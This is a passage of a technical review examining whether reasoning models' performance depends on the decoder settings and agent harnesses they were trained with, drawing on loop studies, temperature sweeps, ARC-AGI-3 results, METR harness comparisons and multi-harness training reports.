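The exact rates depend on how many repeats the definition requires. Raising the threshold from 20 to 60 lowers the rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 37% to 22%. Greedy answers to the same problem are nearly identical, so each rate is based on about 60 separate cases rather than 1,200, and QwQ-32B's 4% amounts to two or three problems. The large gaps between models remain despite both limitations.

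Every model looped less as the temperature rose. At high temperatures the looping largely disappeared, but the OpenThinker students still wrote longer answers than their teacher. Looping was also more common on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

### Two ways to get stuck

Pipis and colleagues attribute the looping to errors in learning. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so a student that loops far more must have learned something wrong. To see how such errors could cause loops, they trained small networks from scratch on a toy task. The network has to move from a start point to a junction with five branches, then reach a goal at the end of one branch.

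They call one mechanism risk aversion. Suppose the teacher takes the correct branch with probability $1-p$ and returns to the start with probability $p$. Returning is easy to learn. The correct branch differs from case to case, and the student cannot tell the $n$ kinds of case apart. With $q_0$ for the student's probability of returning and $q_i$ for its probability of taking branch $i$, training minimises the average loss

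$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The minimum is at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$ and five branches, the student returns to the start with probability 0.30 and takes each branch with probability 0.14. Under greedy choice, the teacher would go straight to the goal, but the student goes back to the start every time.

The trained network behaved much like this. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases under greedy choice, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. Pipis and colleagues then added some wrong turns to the training walks, so that the network also learned to try other branches. At a temperature of 1, this version succeeded about 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The random draw got the network out of the loop but did not teach it which branch to take.

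The other mechanism requires only small errors in the learned probabilities. Here the teacher picks among the five branches at random, and the network learns probabilities close to the correct 0.2. But the small errors persist, and in 80% of successive visits to the junction, the most probable branch was the same as on the visit before. Greedy choice always takes the most probable branch, so the network keeps returning to the same dead end. It succeeded in 44% of cases under greedy choice and about 99% at the positive temperatures tested.

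Pipis and colleagues also removed these loops without changing the decoder. They trained a network on walks that favoured untried branches, and it reached the goal every time with greedy decoding. A model may therefore need randomness only because of a fault that better training could fix.

Repetition makes a loop harder to leave. In two real answers from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 as the loop went on. The researchers cut one of these answers where its final loop began and had the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it with greedy decoding. None of the five continuations looped. When the teacher continued a different answer, in which the student had already repeated the loop several times, all five continuations looped. Whether a model loops therefore depends on the text so far, as well as on its weights and the decoder.

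### Did reinforcement learning cause the loops?

People often cite these results first when they say that reasoning models depend on their decoders. The results are weak evidence for the argument about reinforcement learning, because the models that looped most were trained by imitation. QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, looped least. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the same size, looped about nine times as often. The two models differ in much besides the training method, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning prevents loops, but it doesn't suggest that reinforcement learning causes them.

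Microsoft's Phi-4 models offer a closer comparison, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added. Both models have an odd habit of finding the answer, presenting it, and then endlessly repeating that they will now produce it in plain text. The looping rate was 43% before the added round and 45% after it, which is no real change. If reinforcement learning had adapted the weights to random sampling so that greedy decoding failed, the rate should have risen noticeably. A longer round might have had more effect.

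Pipis and colleagues think their mechanisms can also affect models trained by reinforcement learning. They see such training as roughly like imitating the best of several attempts by the model itself, which still leaves a gap between what the model is shown and what it can learn. That is a reason to expect learning errors in these models too, but not to expect their weights to need a particular decoder.

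*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It applied reinforcement learning to two kinds of starting model and scored the results with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. For models that began as Qwen2.5-Math, the two average scores differed by at most 1.7 points. For models that began as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 12 to 18 points, because greedy decoding made them repeat themselves endlessly. Both kinds had been through reinforcement learning, so the sensitivity to the decoder seems to come from the starting model.

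The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen2.5-Math models could write at most 2,688 tokens and the distilled models 32,768, and a shorter limit leaves less room to loop. Even so, the distilled models remained fragile after reinforcement learning. That fits the earlier loop example, in which random draws masked a flaw during training.

Damage to the weights can produce the same symptom. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight scored 60.6% with greedy decoding and 65.0% at a temperature of 0.6, and the share of answers that looped fell from 28.8% to 18.0%. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed in the same way, was more badly damaged, and randomness didn't help it: it scored 16% to 17% at either setting. Nobody trained either model to suit a decoder after compressing it.

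### Sweeps that find little

When decoding isn't greedy, changing the temperature often makes little difference. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on four sets of competition problems. The model averaged 75.4% at a temperature of 0.6 and 76.0% at 1.0. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gave 120 AIME problems to a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. The model solved 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8, a range of about four problems.

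Google's advice seems much closer to premise 3. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0, says the model's reasoning is optimised for that setting, and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests models on writing programs that build 3D objects, found no such effect in the larger models. Gemini 3 Pro performed about equally well from greedy choice up to a temperature of 1.5 and got worse only at 2.0, losing roughly 10 points on one kind of task and 18 on the other. Gemini 3 Flash was similarly robust. The smallest model, Flash Lite, did best at 0.7, and under greedy choice it used about 63,000 thinking tokens per task.

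Both could be right, since the benchmark doesn't test the mathematics Google specifically warns about. Outsiders will find it hard to settle this on newer models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any temperature a user sends, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 models have also de-emphasised the setting. Most of the evidence about decoders therefore comes from small open models.

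*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found larger effects. Across nine models and three sets of problems, accuracy varied by up to 15% as the temperature changed between 0 and 1, and by up to 8% as the top-p threshold changed. These maximums come from a mixed group of models, so they don't show what reinforcement learning contributes.

Very high temperatures make almost all models perform worse. *p-less Sampling* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model got much worse as the temperature rose towards 2.0 under most truncation rules, though not under the rule the paper proposes. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) found that ordinary chat models, which had no special training in reasoning, failed almost completely at 2.0 with top-p truncation. Since ordinary models fail this way too, the failure can't be evidence that reasoning training adapted a model's weights to its decoder.

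Two decoders can also get the same average score by solving different questions. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models that included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model always solved it under greedy choice and did worse as the temperature rose, or it never solved it under greedy choice, did best at some positive temperature, and did worse at higher ones. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise found that different temperatures solve different hard problems.

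Spreading a fixed number of attempts over several temperatures brings a modest gain. Orly and colleagues worked out the best way to do this, and it beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. The gain was much smaller when they tuned the single temperature to the number of attempts. So the decoder affects which problems a model solves, but a wide range of settings works well enough.

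### Why training can make the decoder matter less

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

$$H = -\sum_i P(i)\log P(i)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reported that entropy fell to a low level during training with the standard reinforcement learning methods.

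The decoder has less effect on which token is chosen when the model's output distribution has low entropy. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens. The table shows how many times in 1,000 draws the decoder would pick the less likely one, first when the more likely token has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, and then when that probability is 0.999.

| Temperature | Favourite at 0.9 | Favourite at 0.999 |
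|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | about 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 188 | 10 |
| 2 | 250 | 31 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 makes the less certain model pick something other than its most likely token 88 more times per 1,000 tokens, and the more certain model about once more. At 2, even the more certain model does so about every 30 tokens, which adds up to many departures in an answer thousands of tokens long. High temperatures cause even more departures with a real vocabulary, which has many thousands of unlikely tokens. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro's scores stay flat up to 1.5 and then drop, although nobody has published its entropy.

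Experiments comparing models before and after reinforcement learning found that training made them less sensitive to sampling temperature. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) sampled 64 answers per problem from a small Qwen model at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Before GRPO, higher temperatures made the model less reliable on easy problems and slightly better on hard ones. After GRPO, the curves for the different temperatures nearly coincided. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a base model got worse above a temperature of 1, while the version trained with reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable. On one set of competition problems, the trained model needed a temperature of 0.9 to produce output as varied as the base model's at 0.6. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* reports that models tolerate high temperatures better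 as training proceeds.

As training makes bad tokens less likely, the weights gradually take over the role of a low temperature or a truncation rule. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* calls this "temperature distillation". The weights adapt to random sampling, but the resulting model works with many decoders, which separates premise 1 from premise 3.

Low entropy alone isn't enough, though. A model deep in a loop also has very low entropy, and its certainty keeps it stuck. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to be more certain, with no reward for right answers. Those models did worse as the test temperature rose, while models trained by reinforcement often did better. Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement moves useful but unlikely tokens only part of the way up the ranking, so a higher temperature helps the decoder reach them.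 This hypothesis is slightly at odds with the flat curves in the other experiments. It implies that two training methods can produce weights that suit different decoders, but the difference comes from what the training rewarded.

### Training at one temperature and testing at another

If weights adapt to their training temperature, they should perform best at that temperature. A full comparison would train copies of a model at several temperatures and test each copy at all of them. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* made part of this comparison by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model at different temperatures and testing them all at 0.6, on two years of AIME and two versions of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

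| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Coding, v5 | Coding, v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The copy trained at 0.6 came last on all four tests, even though it was the only one tested at its training temperature. In the biologists' terms, both newcomers beat the local population. The first two rows differ by 3 points on AIME 2024. Sampling noise is about 0.7 points, but that figure leaves out variation between training runs.

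The explanation is that sampling at 0.6 gave the copy little variety to learn from, and its entropy stayed low throughout training. The copy trained at 1.0 explored more but earned lower rewards early on. A good temperature for learning may therefore not be a good one for use. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* similarly shows that a model trained at 0.6 learned more slowly than one trained at 1.0 when both were tested at 0.6.

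Neither experiment tested the copies at the higher temperatures. The copy trained at 1.0 might have performed best there, which would be the kind of interaction premise 3 requires. But the results at 0.6 already contradict the simple rule that weights work best with the decoder they were trained with.

### Changing when the model stops

Stop rules are also easy to change. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) changes them both to shorten and to lengthen a model's reasoning. To shorten it, the software inserts the token that ends the thinking section, so the model has to answer at once. To lengthen it, the software blocks that token when the model is about to produce it and adds "Wait" instead. Lengthening the reasoning this way raised the paper's 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, but blocking the token too many times led the model into repetitive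 loops.

A stop rule that wasn't used in training did better than the usual one, at least when applied sparingly. The gain was two problems out of 30, and the model had learned from 1,000 worked examples without any reinforcement learning. The result is little evidence of whether reinforcement learning makes weights depend on a stop rule, but it does show that a model's own stopping point isn't always a good one.

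Forcing an early end usually lowers accuracy because it cuts answers short. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote about 23,000 tokens per answer in the tests described above, so a limit of 8,000 would cut off many of its answers. That limit would hurt any weights that reason at such length, so finding out whether weights adapt to a limit would require training copies under short and long limits and testing each copy under both.

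### Changes nobody intended

In practice, greedy choice doesn't always give the same answer, though it is supposed to. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and all the text that follows depends on that choice. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue the same text five times with greedy choice, they got two different answers, one correct and one that missed a case.

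In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model with greedy decoding and changed only the number of GPUs, their type, and how many requests they handled together. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

Small drops in score after a change of decoder are hard to interpret. If switching graphics cards can move a model's score under greedy decoding by several points, a drop of the same size after a change of temperature is weak evidence that the weights had adapted to the old temperature.

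*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that some of the loss could, after all, come from how well the weights fit the engine that runs them. Training improves the weights for the training engine, but users run them on a different engine, where other weights might have done slightly better. This is an example of premise 3 on a very small scale. However, the mismatch concerns rounding, and the paper's remedy is to switch the number format to FP16, which makes the two engines agree more closely.

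### How bad is the damage?

The table grades the main results. "Collapse" means the model fails on a large share of what it could otherwise do, "moderate loss" means a drop of several points or more in a model that still works, and "no clear effect" means a difference of a few points at most.

| Grade | Change | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Greedy choice (Pipis and colleagues) | Small models trained by imitation |
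| Collapse | Temperature of 2.0 with top-p (*Top-H Decoding*) | Ordinary chat models |
| Moderate loss | Greedy choice (*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*) | Imitation, then reinforcement |
| Moderate loss | Temperature of 2.0 (*3DCodeBench*) | Gemini 3 Pro |
| No clear effect | Greedy choice (*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*) | Qwen2.5-Math, then reinforcement |
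| No clear effect | Temperatures from 0.4 to 0.8 (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*) | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement |
| No clear effect | Temperatures from 0 to 1.5 (*3DCodeBench*) | Gemini 3 Pro |

The collapses occur in models that learned by imitation or had no reasoning training, while models trained by reinforcement learning mostly tolerate a wide range of decoders. Premise 3 therefore looks false as a general claim about temperature and truncation. It could still hold for particular models, and testing one model on a full grid of training and test temperatures would take little compute.

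## What happens when the harness is changed?

A lower score after a harness swap is harder to interpret than one after a decoder swap, because a new harness can change the network's input and tools, which a new decoder leaves as they were.

A drop in performance after the harness is changed has three likely causes. The new harness may leave out information that the old one supplied. It may have worse tools, such as a clumsy file editor or a time limit that stops useful commands before they finish. Or its information and tools may be just as good but presented in a form that doesn't fit the habits the model learned in training. Only this third cause supports the argument from mutual adaptation, because missing information and bad tools would lower performance with almost any weights.

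### A lever with four positions

An invented game shows how to separate these causes. One of a lever's four positions opens a door, and the agent gets three tries. During training, the harness listed the positions already tried, and the model learned to choose the lowest position not on the list. It opens the door 75% of the time, which is the best any policy could do.

Suppose a new harness leaves out the list. The model then has no record of its earlier tries, so it picks position 1 every time and succeeds only 25% of the time. Picking at random would succeed with probability $1-(3/4)^3$, or 58%, and no weights could do better without the list. The missing list therefore accounts for 17 points of the 50-point drop. The other 33 points are lost because the model learned a policy that works well only with the list.

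| New harness | Best possible | Trained model | Cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the list | 58% | 25% | Lost information (17 points), habit (33 points) |
| Lever jams on a fifth of tries | 60% | 60% | Worse tool |
| Lists the tries in a format the model can't read | 75% | 25% | Habit |

In the second row, a jam uses up one of the three tries but isn't added to the list. Missing information and bad tools lower what Mu and colleagues call the ceiling, and unsuitable habits increase the mismatch.

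Researchers can look for a mismatch between the weights and the harness in two ways. They can keep the information and tools the same and change only the presentation, as Mu and colleagues did when they reversed the order of the fields. Or they can train the weights further and test the model again under the harness that lowered its score. Missing information or bad tools can't explain the loss of any points the model regains, because the harness hasn't changed. Even then, the model may have lost those points because it had never learned a skill the new harness requires, rather than because it had adapted to the old one.

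### Discarded reasoning on ARC-AGI-3

The largest published effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. An agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. With OpenAI's own harness, the model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

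The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced dropping old messages with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. OpenAI says it trains its models this way and runs them the same way in its products.

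The model had trained with its reasoning retained and did badly when the official harness discarded it. This seems to fit premise 3, but the harness also removed useful information, and a person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly too, whatever they had practised with. OpenAI explains the result mostly in terms of memory, saying that the model thought for less time before each action and learned better over a whole game because it still had its earlier conclusions. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so the test can't show how much came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction.

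The company was testing its own model through its own programming interface, on public games. ARC Prize found a gap in the same direction on games it does not publish. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores for OpenAI's next flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

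| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. More reasoning makes little difference with the Provider Adapter but mostly helps with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model can reconstruct some of what it has lost.

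Oddly, the bottom row shows that Astra scored twice as high under the Standard harness with no reasoning as it did with a little. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. If the setting really turns private reasoning off, discarded reasoning can't explain the 61-point gap in that row, and the loss of older history is the more likely cause.

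ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It keeps the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the context-management features its developer designed for it. When a game was solved under both harnesses, the runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

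ARC Prize also says that the Standard harness provides everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Some of the gap could therefore come from habit. If a model always had its reasoning available in training, then training did little to reward good note-taking, much as the lever model's training did nothing to reward guessing at random. But ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, with an invented shorthand for the state of each game and the moves it planned, so the model evidently had some skill at taking notes. Nobody has measured how much better a model trained to rely on notes would do.

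It is also unclear whether a harness with no connection to OpenAI could reach 99%. The Provider Adapter doesn't settle this, because it relies on OpenAI's context features. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside partner's harness that let the model write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize gives no score for these runs. Even a high score would be hard to compare with those from the other two harnesses, because PRO-LONG's code sandbox is a better tool than either of them offers.

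### When a label decides what is kept

A small difference in how a harness labels messages can also cause it to lose information. DeepSeek-V3.2 follows a rule much like the one in OpenAI's harmony format. A tool result leaves the earlier reasoning in place, but a new user message removes that reasoning while keeping the record of tool calls and results.

Under DeepSeek's rule, each new user message clears the model's earlier reasoning. Terminus, the harness developed for the command-line tasks in Terminal Bench, returns the output of each command as a user message, so the model would lose the reasoning that led to each command. DeepSeek therefore tested the model with thinking switched on in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, where it scored 46.4 on Terminal Bench 2.0. In Terminus, DeepSeek ran the model without thinking, and it scored 39.3.

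The 7-point difference can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the runs also differ in whether the model was thinking. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, DeepSeek's scores stayed between 72 and 74 across its own harness, Claude Code and Roo Code, and with thinking switched off. Its performance on this kind of work doesn't seem to depend on one particular harness.

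Lost information explains the conflict with Terminus, which at first looks like a mismatch between trained weights and unfamiliar code. The retention rule is part of the software that assembles the text, so labelling the command output as a tool result would preserve the reasoning without changing the weights.

### Developers' harnesses against simple loops

If a model's weights depend on the harness their developer built, the model should perform clearly better in that harness than in a generic one. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in February 2026 with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

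METR normally uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex using OpenAI's GPT-5.

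METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two performed about equally. Codex had a longer time horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's own harness looked slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large home advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised their harnesses for their own models. Codex also has a more sophisticated file editor than ReAct, and both products give the model far more detailed instructions. The better tools and the closer fit with trained habits should have favoured the developers' harnesses, but they produced no visible gain. If METR's harnesses kept earlier work visible to the model, that would also explain why the result differs so much from the one on ARC-AGI-3.

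METR's test has some weaknesses. It used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, and GPT-5-Codex may get more out of Codex because it is specialised for coding, though earlier trials with several other models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, showed no major improvement either. METR also thinks small changes to its versions of Claude Code and Codex, such as instructions not to give up early, might have improved results moderately. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to be the problem, since raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens hardly changed its time horizon.

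Some individual runs do suggest that the models had habits that didn't suit the tests. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to save its changes, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use these harnesses interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, whereas its tests run unsupervised. The habits may therefore be mismatched to the kind of task more than to the harness.

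In preliminary measurements, METR also found that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Crossed comparisons are designed to detect this kind of interaction, but neither model's developer made either harness. METR originally designed Triframe for an OpenAI model, though it regards the design as suited to reasoning models in general. As with the hanging commands that Li and colleagues found, a model can work better with a particular harness without having been trained in it.

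### Three kinds of harness overfitting

Companies that train coding agents nevertheless worry about mismatch. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, warns that a model trained in one fixed harness learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. It describes three kinds of overfitting:

- **Format:** the model gets used to one way of writing tool calls, and more of its calls become unreadable when the format changes.
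- **Context structure:** the model relies on the order in which the harness arranges the history, and does worse when a new harness rearranges it.
- **Control flow:** the model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop, and plans badly without those prompts.

All three are mismatches with trained habits, so they are the right kind of evidence for the argument, but the report gives no measurements of them. It says that parsing failures rise "significantly" after a change of format, without giving the number before or after.

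Kuaishou's remedy is to vary the harness during training. It rewrites tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates without changing what the tools do, and adds faults such as missing software and cut-off output. It trains the model in a very simple harness and in several complicated ones, including Claude Code and Codex, but by default evaluates it only in Claude Code. The results show that the model works well in a harness it was trained in, but do not show whether the variety helped it in other harnesses.

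The report has much better data on the effects of worse tools. In a sample of early training runs, about 16% contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent's commands run. One kind of misalignment could leave the model with empty results for about 40 steps. Other faults made the checking program give the wrong verdict, so training rewarded failures or punished successes. The developers first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. After they brought the sandbox error rate below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often. If they had compared only final scores, they could easily have mistaken a broken harness for a fault in the weights.

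### Training in several harnesses at once

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, did measure performance in harnesses that it had left out of training, in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a family of open models. Its approach differs from Kuaishou's. Xiaomi argues against training in commercial harnesses because they contain many instructions that the reward doesn't measure, so a model can learn to ignore them. It instead built small "mini-harnesses", each with a basic loop, a set of tools and a way of managing context, and varied these parts independently.

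In one training run, Xiaomi trained the model with four mini-harnesses and tested it in Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, a simple harness made by outside researchers. The model's average score in these three on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, rose from about 50% to 66%. The gap between its scores in the training harnesses and in these three also narrowed.

Xiaomi repeated the experiment with a smaller model and published the full scores. It started from Qwen3.5-9B, first trained it to imitate a MiMo model, and then applied reinforcement learning in four mini-harnesses. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

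| Harness | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-harness 1 | 58.4 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| Mini-harness 2 | 36.4 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Mini-harness 3 | 54.8 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Mini-harness 4 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| Codex | 48.6 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| Claude Code | 54.8 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| Mini-swe-agent | 60.6 | 65.3 | 66.7 |

The second row is the best sign of a real mismatch in any of these experiments. The original model scored 36.4 in mini-harness 2 and 60.6 in mini-swe-agent. After imitation, it scored 63.9 in mini-harness 2, slightly more than in most of the other harnesses. The information and tools in mini-harness 2 must therefore have been good enough for that score. Most of the original shortfall came from the weights, and training removed it. The model also started with its lowest score in this harness on the report's two other coding tests, and training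 brought those scores level with the rest.

Qwen3.5-9B may never have learned to handle whatever is unusual about mini-harness 2, so it doesn't follow that the model had adapted to some other harness. The mismatch went away when Xiaomi trained the weights, which suggests that fitting weights to one harness need not make them work worse with others.

Comparing the gains from reinforcement learning in the two groups of harnesses gives a rough idea of how much the model learned about the harnesses themselves.

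| Test | Average gain, four training harnesses | Average gain, three other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 7.4 | 3.9 |

Between half and nearly all of the gain carried over to harnesses that the reinforcement learning never used. The rest, at most 3.5 points, may be adaptation to the training harnesses, although some harnesses may also leave less room for improvement. After training, the model scored 66.7 on SWE-bench Verified with mini-swe-agent, an outsider's harness, which matched its average with the developer's own four mini-harnesses.

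Xiaomi trained another copy of the model in a single harness but published no scores for it across the seven harnesses, so we can't tell whether single-harness training would have transferred any worse.

### Moving a harness's help into the weights

Adding harnesses to the training mix doesn't always help. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to use simulated phone and web apps, fix software and query databases. Their base harness was DeepSeek's open-source DeepSeek Harness. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model in the base harness alone and another in both that harness and Claude Code, then tested both copies in the base harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each copy solved at least once in three attempts.

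| Training | Apps | Software | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness only | 60.3 | 24.4 | 66.7 |
| Base harness and Claude Code | 57.6 | 25.6 | 65.7 |
| Harness-S | 67.6 | 38.8 | 73.3 |

The mixture did slightly worse on two of the three tests. Harness-S, the paper's own method, uses other harnesses more selectively. An automated editor first makes many variants of the base harness, each intended to fix a particular kind of failure. During training, the model attempts each task several times in the base harness. If every attempt fails, GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures, so the model tries again in several variants chosen for that task. GRPO then learns from the new attempts, where even a few successes make that comparison possible.

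The method seems to have moved some of the harnesses' help into the model's weights. Before training, choosing the most suitable harness for each app task raised the share solved by about 14 percentage points over the base harness. After training, it added less than one point. The model had learned to do some of what a specialised harness had previously helped it do, such as looking up how an app's functions work before using them. The transfer wasn't complete, because a specialised harness still raised the average success rate per attempt by 4.6 points after training, down from 13.5 before.

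Zhang and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter models, without further training, in Claude Code and in OpenClaw, another outside harness. The Harness-S model beat the other versions in both, but scored lower than it had in the base harness. That drop is consistent with premise 3, though the outside harnesses' tools or context management could equally explain it. Another result counts against the premise: inside Claude Code, the Harness-S model did better than the model that had trained partly in Claude Code. Harness-S is a stronger training method overall, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training in Claude Code, but any benefit from that training was too small to offset Harness-S's advantage.

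### Harness differences against training gains

Training played a much smaller role in the most carefully controlled study, *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected Qwen3-8B's attempts at programming tasks in four harnesses: Aider, SWE-agent, Qwen Code and OpenHands. They first trained the model to imitate successful attempts, then applied reinforcement learning in two ways, using the same data for both.

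The two versions differ in how GRPO compares attempts. "Within" compares only attempts at the same task in the same harness, while "Cross" pools attempts at the task from all four harnesses. If four attempts in one harness succeed and four in another fail, Within gives all eight an advantage of zero, because the results in each harness are identical. Cross gives the successes +1 and the failures −1, so an attempt can earn credit partly for taking place in an easier harness. Le and colleagues confirmed that the Cross advantages carry some information about which harness produced an attempt.

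They then tested the weights on SWE-bench Verified in all four harnesses and in a fifth, a minimal loop they had kept out of training. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Weights | Aider | SWE-agent | Qwen Code | OpenHands | Held-out loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Imitation | 2.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Within | 1.7 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
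| Cross | 2.7 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 4.7 |

The best and worst training harnesses differ by 7.13 percentage points, averaged over these four sets of weights and two further variants. Reinforcement learning raised the average above the imitation model's by only 0.48 points for Within and 0.77 for Cross. In the held-out harness, neither version was significantly better than the imitation model.

Before any of the study's training, the original model already ranges from 2.6% to 8.1% across harnesses, a spread of 5.5 points that the training can't have caused. The 7.13 points therefore don't prove that weights depend on their harness. Better tools, clearer feedback or an easier format could explain the differences, but the study can't separate these causes because the harnesses differ in many ways at once.

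The spread grew afterwards, to 7.6 points for Cross and 8.6 for Within, mainly because both versions improved most in OpenHands. This could be a small sign of adaptation to that harness. But OpenHands also produced more successful attempts in the training data than any other harness, so the improvement may instead come from the model having more good examples to learn from.

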